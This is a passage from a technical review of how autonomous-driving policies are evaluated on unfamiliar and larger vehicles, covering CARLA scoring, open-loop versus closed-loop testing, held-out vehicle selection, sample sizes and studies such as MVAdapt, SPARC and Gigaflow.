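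The off-road rate should be measured using the vehicle's whole footprint, as it is in Gao and colleagues' benchmark. If a simulator checks only the vehicle's centre, a 2.6-metre-wide vehicle can hang 1.3 metres over the kerb before it counts as off-road. Leaving the lane, however, can be correct. TIER IV's *Out of Lane*, a page of documentation for self-driving software, gives the example of a large vehicle whose footprint leaves its lane in a narrow turn.

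Failure thresholds that scale with the vehicle can distort a sweep across vehicle sizes. By default, Foretellix's *lane departure* check for simulated drives triggers when 15% of the vehicle's width has left the lane. That is 30 centimetres for a 2-metre-wide car and 39 centimetres for a 2.6-metre-wide vehicle, so the wider vehicle can go further into the next lane without triggering the check. Setting the threshold as a fixed distance avoids this.

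Minimum clearance is the smallest distance between the vehicle's footprint and any obstacle during a drive. It reveals near misses that a collision count leaves out. But it falls as the vehicle gets wider, even with perfect steering, so the tester should compare it with the specialist's clearance at the same width.

CARLA's driving score combines several kinds of failure. For each route it is

driving score = R · P

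where R is the percentage of the route completed and P is a penalty factor that starts at 1. Off-road stretches don't count towards completion. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, each collision multiplies P by 0.50 for a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle or 0.65 for a static object. Running a red light multiplies it by 0.70 and running a stop sign by 0.80. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces this product with

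P = 1 / (1 + sum of c · n)

where n is the number of infractions of each kind and c is the weight of that kind, such as 0.70 for hitting a vehicle and 0.60 for a static object.

Under the 1.0 rules, a vehicle that finishes its route but scrapes one wall scores 65, the same as one that stops safely after 65% of the route. The score therefore doesn't distinguish between these opposite responses to a narrow gap. Route completion alone can be even more misleading. Oh and Park report an unfamiliar truck that completed 100% of its routes with a driving score of only 30.

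Multiplying penalties also rewarded policies for stopping early. Under the 1.0 rules, a policy that hits five static objects, at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the route, scores 12 if it finishes and 21 if it stops just before the third collision. CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 because participants had learned to stop early, and it advises against comparing scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1. With the new formula, the same policy scores 25 if it finishes and 23 if it stops at that point. Version 2.1 also penalises vehicles that are slower than nearby traffic, which could lower the score of a loaded lorry that is right to go slowly.

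An overall score can hide how a policy performs on the manoeuvres where size matters most. Gao and colleagues found that two models both scored 0.46 on one simulator's benchmark, although one passed 51% of the turns and the other 68%. A test of larger vehicles should therefore report results for tight turns and narrow gaps separately. The simplest main measure is the share of drives that end in a collision, a road departure or a failure to finish in time, with a count for each cause.

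### Why matching a recorded path is not enough

Open-loop testing compares a policy's planned paths with recorded human drives. It takes few resources but can miss failures that appear once the policy drives. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found that two models with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in driving performance.

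Later models show the same problem. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven methods. UniAD had the smallest path error but the second-lowest driving score in CARLA. Across all seven, path error and driving score had a rank correlation of −0.36, which could easily arise by chance with so few methods. NAVSIM is an open-loop benchmark that checks whether a four-second plan would cause a collision or leave the road. Its score had a correlation of 0.90 with driving score across eight methods.

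A model with a good NAVSIM score may still be unable to turn a corner. Gao and colleagues found that four models planned 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns successfully but passed only 9–68% when they had to drive turns in closed-loop simulators. Small heading errors were part of the cause. When the researchers rotated each plan to correct the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees, 36 of 71 previously failed turns succeeded. When they rotated the plans by the same angle in a random direction, only 3 did. These tests used ordinary cars, and a longer vehicle has less room for such errors.

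The recorded path may also be wrong for a larger vehicle. A policy that steers a bus along a car's recorded path has zero path error, while one that correctly takes the corner wider has a higher error. In an open-loop test, a tester can catch some bad plans with little effort by checking the planned path against the bus's footprint, but the plans that pass still need a closed-loop test.

### Which vehicles to hold out

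The most direct way to test larger vehicles is to hold out the largest values of one dimension, for example by training on widths up to 2.5 metres and testing on wider vehicles. Any change in failures then comes from width. The weakness is that real vehicles rarely get wider without also getting longer and heavier.

A grid of test settings can cover combinations of vehicle properties. Grooten and colleagues trained on one car with its engine power and mass each varied from 75% to 125% of normal, then tested with each varied from 50% to 150%. This gave 441 settings, 320 of them outside the training range. But only 25 of those 320 exceeded the upper training limit in both power and mass, and many had less power or mass than any training car. The hardest settings were light cars with powerful engines. In a similar grid of widths and lengths, an average over all settings outside the training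 range would include many small vehicles, so only the upper part of the grid can be used to measure failure on larger ones.

Grooten and colleagues also selected statistical outliers with an isolation forest. This algorithm repeatedly splits a dataset at random and ranks an item as more unusual if it takes fewer splits to separate it from the rest. The researchers held out the most unusual 20% of about 500 cars. These included both a tiny racing kart and a bulky pickup truck, so the result measures how a policy handles unusual vehicles rather than larger ones.

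A catalogue of named vehicles has realistic combinations of size, mass and engine, which helps a company find out whether a policy can drive a particular truck. But it cannot show which property caused a failure. Oh and Park held out both a huge truck and a tiny car, so their average over unfamiliar vehicles doesn't measure performance on larger vehicles alone.

Papers differ in what they call extrapolation. Benjamins and colleagues use the word only if every property lies outside its training range. By their definition, testing a 2.6-metre-wide vehicle of ordinary length is interpolation, even though the policy has never driven anything that wide. Testers should therefore report the vehicle's actual dimensions.

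However engineers select the test vehicles, they must not use them to choose between versions of a policy. Grooten and colleagues chose between versions of theirs using only settings inside the training range. In Gao and colleagues' study, five models had a "home" benchmark, which their developers had trained on or reported results for. These models passed an average of 64% of the turns on their home benchmark and 36% on the other two.

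### How many drives the comparison needs

If a policy has no failures in n independent drives, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper 95% confidence limit. Several of the policies that Tang and colleagues tested had no collisions in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

Comparing a policy with a specialist takes more drives. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each of them needs about

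n = 7.85 · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Failure rates | Drives needed for each policy |
|---|---|
| 20% and 12% | 330 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 23,500 |

With only 100 drives each, the 8-point gap in the invented example would have a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 18 points. When failures are ten times rarer, detecting a doubling of the failure rate takes about ten times as many drives.

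Running the policy and the specialist on the same routes can reduce the number of routes needed. Suppose both fail on 11% of routes, only the policy fails on 9%, and only the specialist fails on 1%. The failure rates are again 20% and 12%, but about 120 shared routes are enough. The reduction is smaller if tiny differences in the starting position often change the outcome.

Repeated drives on the same road are not independent, so they add less information than the same number of independent drives would. In one simulator, Gao and colleagues tested models on 99 turns from eight starts each, or up to 792 drives per model. The best model passed 68%, with a 95% interval from 51% to 83%. If all 792 drives had been independent, the interval would have been about 65–71%.

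More test drives also cannot make up for too few training runs. Suppose the true failure rate on the wider vehicle varies between training seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, for both the policy and the specialist. With three seeds each, the standard error of the gap between their average failure rates is at least 4.1 points, no matter how many drives the tester adds, so even an 8-point gap is uncertain. With ten seeds each, the minimum falls to 2.2 points.

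Testers can make failures more common by choosing narrow gaps and tight corners, where a small difference in width matters most. The resulting failure rate does not apply to ordinary driving. Testers can also compare minimum clearance, which provides information even when nothing goes wrong. If minimum clearance has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres across drives, about 175 drives with each policy are enough to detect a 3-centimetre difference in the average.

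## Simulator experiments with unfamiliar vehicles

Two recent simulator studies each tested a learned driving policy on vehicles that its training did not include. MVAdapt, by Oh and Park, drives city routes in CARLA, and SPARC, by Grooten and colleagues, races cars in the game Gran Turismo 7. Neither these studies nor the earlier experiments widened one vehicle step by step while holding everything else fixed. Their results concern unusual vehicles in general, and only partly larger ones.

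### Earlier tests of extrapolation

Researchers first measured this kind of extrapolation on much simpler tasks. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) used six tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated robot walk, and varied properties such as pole length, mass and motor power. Policies trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded in 78% of trials when training and testing used one fixed setting, and in 71% when both drew settings from the same moderate range. Their score on unfamiliar settings was 48%.

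That 48% combines three tests, and in two of them the policy had trained on a single setting. In the other, the policy had trained on a range of settings and was tested on more extreme values on both sides of it, so the test poles could be shorter as well as longer. Results also varied a lot by task. PPO's score on a one-legged hopping robot fell from 86% to 10%, while another algorithm, A2C, still balanced the pole in 94% of trials. Packer and colleagues also trained policies on the extreme settings, which could have helped to separate the added difficulty of those settings from the extrapolation gap, but their summary scores leave those runs out.

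In *MADRaS*, Santara, Rudra and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test with cars in a racing simulator. They trained policies on one or two cars and tested them on five others with different engines and, in most cases, different masses. In the test cars, a policy trained on a 1,550-kilogram car covered an average of 30% of the track, and one trained on a 650-kilogram buggy covered 1%. Training on both raised the average to 48%, although coverage in one test car fell from 77% to 30%.

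In the oddest result, the policy trained on the 1,550-kilogram car covered only 0.1% of the track when it drove a test car with the same mass, driven wheels and height of centre of mass. The two cars evidently differed in some other way that matters. Santara and colleagues don't report the cars' dimensions.

Tang and colleagues changed the traffic but kept the ego vehicle the same. Their method trains a policy to maximise its average reward over the worst outcomes, with an adjustable setting for the share of outcomes that counts. In a left turn across faster or denser traffic than in training, a policy with this share set to 2% completed every turn without a collision, while PPO's collision rate rose from 4% to between 15% and 49%. But in the highway merge described earlier, a policy with the same setting almost never merged. Caution helps in unfamiliar conditions if waiting eventually solves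 the problem. A wide vehicle can wait for an oncoming car to pass, but waiting won't help it fit between parked cars on a street that is too narrow.

In 2024, Ajak, Ong and Malik compared how several imitation-learning systems handle a change of ego vehicle (the vehicle being driven). Oh and Park credit them with pointing out the need for work on this problem in complete driving systems that start from camera images.

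### How MVAdapt uses a vehicle's properties

MVAdapt builds on TransFuser++, a driving network that takes in camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses). Its scene encoder, which turns these inputs into features, had been trained only on the Lincoln MKZ. Oh and Park froze the encoder, so their training did not change how the system processes a scene. At each moment, the encoder produces eight vectors, one for each point on the path the system will plan.

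A small second network, the physics encoder, compresses a description of the vehicle into one more vector. The description includes the vehicle's dimensions, wheelbase and mass, the three coordinates of its centre of mass, the wheel radius, the engine's maximum speed and torque curve, and the details of each gear.

Cross-attention then combines the vehicle with the scene. In its standard form, it gives scene vector i a weight proportional to

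exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

where q is a vector computed from the physics code, kᵢ is a vector computed from scene vector i, and d is the number of entries in each. The output is a mixture of the scene vectors in these proportions, so the same street can produce different mixtures for a lorry and a small car. MVAdapt stacks four layers of this kind. A final network turns the result into eight waypoints, and a PID controller steers, accelerates and brakes to follow them.

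The autopilot's demonstrations covered 27 vehicles, with about 1 million frames in all, and Oh and Park kept only drives without accidents.

### Scores on unseen vehicles

Oh and Park compared MVAdapt with the original TransFuser++, which they ran unchanged on each new vehicle. They also compared it with URMA and BodyTransformer, two designs they adapted from research on robots with many different bodies. These two received the same vehicle properties and training data as MVAdapt. The table gives average CARLA driving scores.

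| Model | 27 training vehicles | 31 unseen vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, unadapted | 19.31 | 28.77 |
| URMA-style | 33.25 | 24.39 |
| BodyTransformer-style | 36.92 | 23.21 |
| MVAdapt | 78.21 | 63.02 |

TransFuser++ scored 80.27 in the Lincoln, the car it was trained on. A single MVAdapt network drove its 27 training vehicles almost as well.

MVAdapt's 15-point drop on unseen vehicles came entirely from infractions. It completed 96.8% of the average route, against 96.6% in the training vehicles, but its penalty factor fell from 0.80 to 0.65. Hitting one more vehicle on nearly half of the routes would cause a fall that large. Running red lights would also lower the factor, and Oh and Park don't break the infractions down by type.

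The two groups of vehicles are not equally hard, so the drop isn't a clean measure of extrapolation. The unadapted model had trained on neither group (except for the Lincoln, if that was one of the 27), and it did better on the unseen one. MVAdapt's lead over it shrank from 59 points on the training vehicles to 34 on the unseen ones. The URMA-style and BodyTransformer-style models led the unadapted model by 14 and 18 points on the training vehicles but trailed it by 4 and 6 on the unseen ones, even though they had access to every unseen vehicle's true dimensions and the unadapted model drove everything as a Lincoln.

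The unseen group includes large and small catalogue models held out of training, as well as vehicles whose physical properties Oh and Park drew at random from ranges they considered realistic. CARLA's physics settings change properties such as mass, gearing and wheel radius without resizing the bodywork, so the random vehicles probably have ordinary catalogue bodies. Some of their values may also lie inside the training range. The average score of 63.02 therefore mixes interpolation, unusual combinations of properties, and extrapolation above and below the training range, and it could hide a much lower score on the largest vehicles.

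In one test that bears directly on size, MVAdapt took a Tesla Cybertruck through a right turn where the URMA-style model misjudged the turning radius and got stuck behind another car, about two-thirds of the way along its route. Oh and Park attribute MVAdapt's success to the vehicle's dimensions in its input. An easy check would be to repeat the turn with a false width or length in the input and see whether the planned path changes.

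### What produced the gain

MVAdapt was trained on 27 vehicles, whereas the unadapted model was trained on one, and it also receives a description of each vehicle. Training the same network on all 27 vehicles without the descriptions would separate the effects of these two differences. This would be a small-scale version of domain randomisation. Oh and Park report a comparison close to this on another CARLA benchmark, Town05 Long.

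| Version | Driving score |
|---|---|
| TransFuser++ baseline | 25.4 |
| Properties appended directly to the features | 32.1 |
| Cross-attention without the physics encoder | 28.9 |
| Full MVAdapt | 82.5 |

The version without the physics encoder might be the missing control, but the paper describes it in one place as lacking the encoder and in another as lacking any physics information. The paper also doesn't identify the vehicles used in this test.

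Strangely, neither partial version gains as much as 7 points over the baseline, but the full system gains 57. Oh and Park conclude that raw properties are not enough and that the network has to learn how a vehicle's body changes which parts of the scene matter. They may be right, but the physics encoder is a small network that only reprocesses numbers the other version already had. A 50-point effect from it suggests that the simpler versions may also have trained badly. The URMA-style and BodyTransformer-style models may have too, since they score low even on their own training vehicles, so their failure is only weak evidence that a description of the vehicle does harm.

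A network can also learn only so much about vehicle properties from 27 examples. If the description uses five points on the torque curve and five gears, each vehicle has 10 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 5 = 35 numbers. Even a linear rule for adjusting one waypoint in one scene would have 36 unknowns, counting the constant, and 27 vehicles supply only 27 equations. Many rules would fit every training vehicle perfectly but disagree about a new one. For example, a network could adjust its path for a wide vehicle based on the vehicle's gear ratios rather than its width.

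### Whether the controller or the cameras explain the loss

A poor driving score in a new vehicle can mean that the planned path was wrong, that the controller followed a good path badly, or that the network misjudged the scene because the cameras had moved.

MVAdapt sends its waypoints through a PID controller that isn't adjusted for the vehicle. Santara and colleagues also used one set of PID settings throughout, but note that engineers should ideally tune them for each car. The unadapted model scored 19 on the 27 training vehicles, while MVAdapt scored 78 on the same vehicles with its own fixed controller, so most of the unadapted model's loss must come from the paths it planned, not the controller.

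This argument can't be made for the unseen vehicles, because nobody has reported how well the controller follows a good path in them. Having MVAdapt's controller follow the autopilot's path in each unseen vehicle would show this. If the vehicle still hit things, a better policy would not have helped much.

MVAdapt's inputs also omit the maximum steering angle, which the controller depends on. The tightest circle that the rear axle can follow has radius L / tan(δ), where δ is now the largest angle to which the front wheels turn. With a 3-metre wheelbase, that radius is 4.3 metres if the wheels turn 35 degrees and 3 metres if they turn 45. Oh and Park credit MVAdapt with having learned each vehicle's minimum turning radius, but the network can only estimate the maximum steering angle from properties that happened to go with it in the training vehicles. Oh and Park list steering response and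 delay as future work.

Earlier work by Liu and colleagues shows that choosing a better path helps even when the controller stays the same. Their fire truck reached only 60–70% of the points on paths that ignored its properties. They then sampled 100 paths and weighted each by how well the truck was predicted, based on its training, to follow it. On the reweighted paths the truck reached 70–90% of the points, so better paths solved only part of the problem.

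Camera position is harder to rule out. Oh and Park don't report where the camera and lidar sat on each vehicle. If the sensors stayed where they were on the Lincoln, a taller vehicle's own roof might have blocked them. If they moved up with the roof, the frozen scene encoder received views unlike those in its training. MVAdapt's good scores on the 27 training vehicles show that the encoder's features still contained enough information to drive by. But because the description identifies the vehicle, the layers after the encoder could have learned a separate correction for each of those vehicles, and they would have none for an unseen body.

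Separate scores for the two kinds of unseen vehicle would help explain why the policy does worse on them. A vehicle with random physics and a familiar body presumably has familiar camera views, so its lower scores would come mainly from control. If the body was held out of training, its size and camera position could both lower the score.

### The held-out truck

The Carla Cola truck is the only named large vehicle with its own result. Oh and Park call it a severe physical outlier but don't give its dimensions. Without further training, MVAdapt scored 30.37 in the truck, with a penalty factor of 0.30. Two or three collisions with vehicles on every route would produce a factor that low. After fine-tuning on about 37,000 frames of truck driving, the score rose to 61.90 and the penalty factor to 0.62, which is roughly what one such collision per route would produce.

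The truck got about as much data as an average training vehicle, since 1 million frames divided among 27 vehicles is about 37,000 each. The experiment is therefore close to including the truck as a 28th training vehicle, although Oh and Park present it as adaptation from very little data, about 3% of the original training set. The truck still ended up 16 points below the training vehicles' average.

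Without a truck specialist, there's no way to tell how much of that remaining shortfall is due to added difficulty. The fine-tuned model scored 61.90 in the truck, so a well-trained specialist should score at least that. MVAdapt's extrapolation gap before fine-tuning was therefore at least 31 points, and it would be 45 if a specialist could reach 75.

Fine-tuning doubled the score by changing the network's waypoints while leaving the PID controller as it was, which is partial evidence that the controller didn't cause the low score. The truck's camera viewpoint could still be a cause, because training on 37,000 frames recorded from the truck would also teach the network to compensate for it. The evidence is limited, since Oh and Park describe their benchmark as six routes in six towns and report no repeated training runs. One more collision with a vehicle on one route could lower a six-route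 average by up to 7 points. The 31-point gain is much larger than that, but the comparison with a 78-point average is less certain.

### Inferring the car from recent driving

SPARC takes the opposite approach. As described earlier, it withholds the vehicle's properties at test time and estimates a short code for them from recent driving. It builds on Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method that Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021 for legged robots, which trains a policy in two phases. In the first, an informed policy, which receives the true properties, learns by reinforcement learning, and the engineers freeze its best version. In the second, the network that processes the history, called the history adapter, learns to match that version's code by minimising the average of

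(z − ẑ)²

where z is the code and ẑ is the adapter's estimate.

SPARC runs both phases at once, so the history adapter has to learn a code that keeps changing, and the deployed policy regularly copies its other layers from the informed one. The history-based policy drives during training, so it learns to estimate the code in situations that its own mistakes create, much as DAgger collects corrections for a policy's own errors. When Grooten and colleagues let the informed policy drive instead, the share of held-out cars that completed the Nürburgring fell from 89.0% to 85.4%, with no change on two other tracks. They think SPARC beats Rapid Motor Adaptation because it doesn't depend on picking one frozen version of the informed policy, which may suit some cars better than others.

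The main test held out the roughly 100 cars that the study's algorithm had ranked as most unusual. The policies trained on the other 400 or so, with nine types of tyre chosen at random. The table shows the percentage of held-out cars that completed a lap.

| Inputs at test time | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 95.15% | 81.88% | 100% |
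| Observation and history | 92.56% | 86.73% | 99.33% |
| Same, Rapid Motor Adaptation | 97.09% | 77.99% | 100% |
| Same, SPARC | 98.06% | 89.00% | 100% |
| Observation and true properties | 90.94% | 89.64% | 85.33% |

Grand Valley is a 5-kilometre road circuit, the Nürburgring is five times as long, and the rallycross track is a 1-kilometre mix of dirt and tarmac. SPARC does well on all three, but the ranking of the other policies changes from track to track. History alone does not always help, since on Grand Valley the policy that simply received its recent observations and actions did worse than one with no history.

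Lap times favour SPARC less than completion rates do. Grooten and colleagues divide each lap time by that of the game's built-in driver and count an unfinished lap as 2. On Grand Valley, the averages are 1.049 for SPARC, 1.064 for the observation-only policy and 1.135 for the informed policy. Without the unfinished laps, they are about 1.03, 1.02 and 1.05. The observation-only policy was therefore slightly faster than SPARC on completed laps, though the two policies completed laps in slightly different sets of cars.

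### Why the informed policy fell behind

On the training cars, the policy that was given each car's true mass, power and dimensions set the fastest average lap times on all three tracks and finished with at least 99% of the cars. It had trouble with the unusual cars.

Grooten and colleagues suggest that the informed policy does worse because it has no history, since recent driving may reveal things that the current observation leaves out. They offer this explanation only for their other Gran Turismo experiment, the power-and-mass grid, where there was little difference to explain. Outside the training range, the informed policy completed laps in 99.27% of the settings and SPARC in 99.90%, a difference of about two settings out of 320. The policy with a plain history did worse than the informed policy, completing laps in 98.33%.

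The explanation fits the unusual cars even less well. The observation-only policy has no history either, and it beat the informed policy on Grand Valley and the rallycross track. The informed policy differed only in also receiving a description of the car. For a tiny kart, that description contains numbers outside the training range. The informed policy's layers consist of ReLU units, so its response to such numbers continues along the slopes it had at the edge of the training data. SPARC avoids this particular problem because its history adapter never receives the kart's properties. The adapter learned to imitate codes for ordinary cars, so it will probably produce something close to one of those.

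In March 2025 the developers of Gran Turismo 7 changed the game's physics, which provided an accidental test of the two explanations. Grooten and colleagues ran their old policies in the new version on the Grand Valley track. The figures appear to come from one training run per policy.

| Inputs at test time | Familiar cars, before and after | Unusual cars, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 100% → 89% | 93% → 75% |
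| Observation and history | 99% → 89% | 94% → 73% |
| Same, Rapid Motor Adaptation | 99% → 95% | 95% → 82% |
| Same, SPARC | 100% → 98% | 98% → 97% |
| Observation and true properties | 100% → 99.8% | 93% → 91% |

The results after the physics update suggest that the lack of history is not the informed policy's main weakness. In familiar cars it did better than every other policy, even though its input did not describe the new physics and it had no record of recent driving from which to detect the change. The policy with a plain history lost 10 points. The informed policy had more trouble with unusual cars under the old physics than with familiar cars under the new. This is consistent with out-of-range inputs causing the harm, because its description of the car was inside the training range for the familiar cars and outside it for many of the unusual ones.

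An easy, direct test would be to replace every out-of-range property in the informed policy's input with the nearest value from training, then run the laps again for each unusual car. If completion rose to the level of the other policies, the out-of-range values caused the gap. The test wouldn't detect problems caused by unfamiliar combinations of familiar values, which some cars would still have. None of the policies had both the true properties and a history at test time, so another useful experiment would give one policy both.

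### When a description of the vehicle helps

The informed policy did better than the observation-only policy in some tests and worse in others. The share of unusual cars it finished with was 8 percentage points higher on the Nürburgring and 16 points higher on Grand Valley after the physics update, but 4 points lower on the original Grand Valley and 15 points lower on the rallycross track.

One possible reason is that knowing the car matters more on some tracks than on others. On Grand Valley and the rallycross track, the observation-only policy already finished with 100% of the training cars, so a description of the car could not raise that figure. The informed policy may therefore have learned little about what the numbers in the description meant, and unusual values could only make it drive worse. On the Nürburgring, the observation-only policy finished with 96% of the training cars and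 the informed policy with 99%, and the description also helped with unusual cars there. The physics update is consistent with this explanation, since the observation-only policy struggled in the new version even with familiar cars.

The number of unfamiliar properties may matter as well, and an unusual car can have many at once. In the power-and-mass grid, only two properties left their training ranges, each by at most half the width of its range, and the informed policy did slightly better than the observation-only one (99.27% against 98.75%). Grooten and colleagues also tested simulated walking robots in winds up to twice as strong as in training. The informed policy earned about a third more reward than the observation-only one on two of the three robots, and the difference on the other robot was well within the variation between runs.

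These patterns rest on only three training runs per policy. The difference between the informed and observation-only policies is not significant at the 5% level on any of the three tracks alone, nor is SPARC's 7-point lead over the informed policy on Grand Valley. The rallycross result is especially uncertain, with a standard error of almost 6 points for the informed policy.

If the pattern holds, supplying the size as an input should work relatively well for the 2.6-metre vehicle, because only one of its dimensions is outside the training range, and only slightly. A bus is more like the kart, because several of its dimensions are far outside the range for passenger cars. For both the 2.6-metre vehicle and the bus, the training has to include enough narrow gaps and tight corners for the network to need the size.

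### How little a race track tests width

Grooten and colleagues included width among the properties they used to rank their cars, but it can't have had much effect on whether a car finished. In the middle of a 10-metre-wide track, a 2-metre-wide car has 4 metres of clearance on each side, and a 2.5-metre-wide car has 3.75. In a 3-metre city lane, the same change halves the clearance, from 50 centimetres to 25. A circuit also has no parked cars to squeeze between and no narrow streets where a car has to wait for an oncoming vehicle. SPARC's history adapter would be little help with width in a city, because a car's motion reveals almost nothing about how wide it is.

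Whether to clip the input also depends on the setting. Replacing an out-of-range width with the nearest training value might well help an informed policy on a race track, where 10 centimetres hardly matter and an unfamiliar input can make the policy drive worse. On a city street, clipping would make the policy plan for a width of 2.5 metres while driving a vehicle 2.6 metres wide.

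## Training on a wider range of vehicle sizes

The most direct remedy is to train on a wider range of vehicle sizes. A policy trained on vehicles up to 3 metres wide doesn't have to extrapolate to one that is 2.6 metres wide. This approach suits road vehicles especially well because the law limits their size. Widths up to 3 metres cover every ordinary lorry in Europe and the United States, and lengths up to 13.5 metres cover every rigid lorry and two-axle bus that the EU allows.

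Four self-play systems from 2025 and 2026 use domain randomisation of vehicle size, drawing a new size for each vehicle in each training episode. All four give the policy the vehicle's dimensions as an input. Their papers don't report how often the policy fails at each size, or any test on a size outside the training range.

### How Gigaflow covers pedestrians and trucks with one policy

Gigaflow, the earliest of the four, picks each road user's length uniformly at random between 0.8 and 7 metres and its width between 0.8 and 3 metres. If the width exceeds the length, the simulator reduces it to match. The resulting footprints range from about that of a pedestrian to that of a medium truck. The policy receives the road user's length and width, its limits on speed and acceleration, and two numbers for how strongly it responds to throttle and steering. The policy doesn't receive the wheelbase,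 which the simulator sets according to the length.

The simulator then places up to 150 road users on one of eight maps, which have 136 kilometres of road in total. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made 128 variants of these maps by rescaling, shearing and flipping them. On a map shrunk by 10%, the corners are as tight for a 7-metre vehicle as the original corners would be for a 7.8-metre one. The policy therefore practises tighter manoeuvres, but its length input is still 7 metres, so it doesn't learn how to respond to an input of 7.8.

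Each road user has to reach a goal that can be anywhere on the map. At every step the policy chooses one of 12 combinations of changes in forward and sideways acceleration, and the simulator works out the steering angle from the wheelbase. For example, moving the rear axle around a circle of 10-metre radius at 5 metres per second takes a sideways acceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared in any vehicle. The simulator turns the front wheels by 16 degrees if the wheelbase is 2.9 metres and by 23 degrees if it is 4.2 metres. The policy therefore does not have to learn that a longer vehicle needs more steering. It still has to learn where the rest of the body goes, because the simulator checks the vehicle's corners as well as its centre when penalising it for leaving the road.

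Gigaflow runs 38,400 of these worlds at once and trains a single policy on the experience of all the road users. The policy has about three million parameters, and a second network of the same size estimates future reward during training. A full run covers 1.6 billion kilometres in under 10 days on eight graphics processors. At less than $5 per million kilometres, that costs less than $8,000, so repeating the training with larger vehicles would be cheap compared with recording human drivers in buses.

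Cusumano-Towner and colleagues changed only the vehicle's dimensions in a few examples. A slender vehicle squeezed past an obstacle, a compact one made a U-turn, and a larger one made a three-point turn. The policy had evidently learned to choose a different manoeuvre when the size required it, which it could not have done by smoothly adjusting its steering. But these are single examples, without failure rates.

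Gigaflow's best-known result, more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, doesn't cover its largest vehicles. For that test, the researchers limited lengths to 2–5.5 metres and widths to 1.5–2.5 metres. They also added 10 centimetres to the vehicle size given to the policy, which makes it leave a little more room. Even with 10 centimetres added on both sides, the widest car has a width input of 2.7 metres, well within Gigaflow's training limit of 3, so the policy doesn't have to extrapolate as one trained only up to 2.5 metres would.

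### Three later systems

| System | Lengths in training | Widths in training | Results reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | 0.8–7 m | 0.8–3 m | Benchmark, with a few examples of size |
| TerraTransfer | 3.5–5.5 m | 1.5–2.5 m | Scenario difficulty |
| Tartu study | Bicycle to bus | Bicycle to bus | Benchmark and type of failure |
| SHRED | 3.5–5.5 m, trucks 6.1–12.2 m | 1.5–2.5 m | Type of road user |

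TerraTransfer uses Gigaflow's vehicle dynamics, but Xiong and colleagues narrowed the sizes to those of passenger cars because their policy controls only vehicles. The 2.6-metre vehicle is therefore outside TerraTransfer's range, although it is within Gigaflow's. In TerraTransfer's second training stage, a camera network learns to reproduce the internal features of the self-play policy. The final system reuses the layers that process the vehicle's dimensions without changing them. To cover larger vehicles, engineers would have to repeat the self-play stage, which took about 1,500 processor-hours, and probably the camera stage, which took another 80.

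*SHRED* (October 2026) includes the longest vehicles, with trucks up to 12.2 metres long, but its width range for all vehicles stops at 2.5 metres. A bus 12 metres long and 2.55 metres wide is therefore within the training range for length but slightly outside it for width. *SHRED* gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists separate dynamics and rewards, though cars and trucks share one model.

The longest of these trucks also cannot turn as tightly as real ones. SHRED sets the wheelbase to 0.6 times the length, as Gigaflow does, and limits the steering angle to 31.5 degrees. A 12.2-metre truck then has a wheelbase of 7.3 metres, and its front axle can follow a circle no smaller than 14 metres in radius, so it could not turn within the 12.5-metre outer radius that EU law requires. The front axle of the 12-metre bus described earlier can follow a circle of 12-metre radius, but no truck in SHRED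 longer than about 10.5 metres can do so. A policy trained on these trucks may learn to avoid turns that a real bus can make.

SHRED provides evidence that variety in training helps, but its two comparisons varied the kinds of road users in training, not the size of the ego vehicle. Giving all road users the same dynamics and rewards lowered the realism of the simulated traffic from 0.721 to 0.686, with the largest drop for vehicles. In a separate test on 80 difficult planning scenarios, the full system scored 67.5, while a version trained among scripted pedestrians and no cyclists scored 54.2.

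The Tartu study, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (August 2026), trained two policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with vehicles ranging from the size of a bicycle to that of a bus. The policies choose the steering angle directly, so unlike Gigaflow's, they have to learn how steering depends on vehicle size. The simulator also varied three properties hidden from the policy: tyre friction, and the strength of the vehicle's response to steering and acceleration commands, by up to 10% either way. Without the variation in response, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where vehicles respond differently. This result supports domain randomisation in general, although none of the three properties is a vehicle dimension.

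The policies still had trouble judging the space around ordinary cars, whose sizes are well inside the training range. The researchers reviewed 56 failures in Waymax, a simulator based on recorded drives, and almost half were errors of clearance. In 18% of the failures the vehicle drove too close to the road edge and hit it, and in 13% it left too little room when passing another vehicle. In another 14% it was driving beside the edge, turned away too sharply and hit the edge with its rear end. At the policy's sharpest steering angle, 38 degrees, the tail of the 1.8-metre-wide car described earlier swings out by only about 9 centimetres, so the vehicles in this last group were probably already very close to the edge.

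Interpolation doesn't guarantee good driving. Gigaflow collided in 0.43% of Waymax scenarios, while the better of the two Tartu policies collided in 2.20%. The Tartu policies are smaller and were trained on much less experience, and their maps and simulator also differ, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered most.

### A test with unfamiliar goals

Policies trained by self-play can also fail in ways unrelated to vehicle size. In *Building Reliable Sim Driving Agents by Scaling Self-Play*, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on scenes taken from recorded traffic. It reached its goal in 99.8% of cases across 10,000 scenes it had not trained on. When the researchers placed goals behind the vehicles, no agent reached one. The policy learned to reach these goals only after fine-tuning on 13 hand-made scenes.

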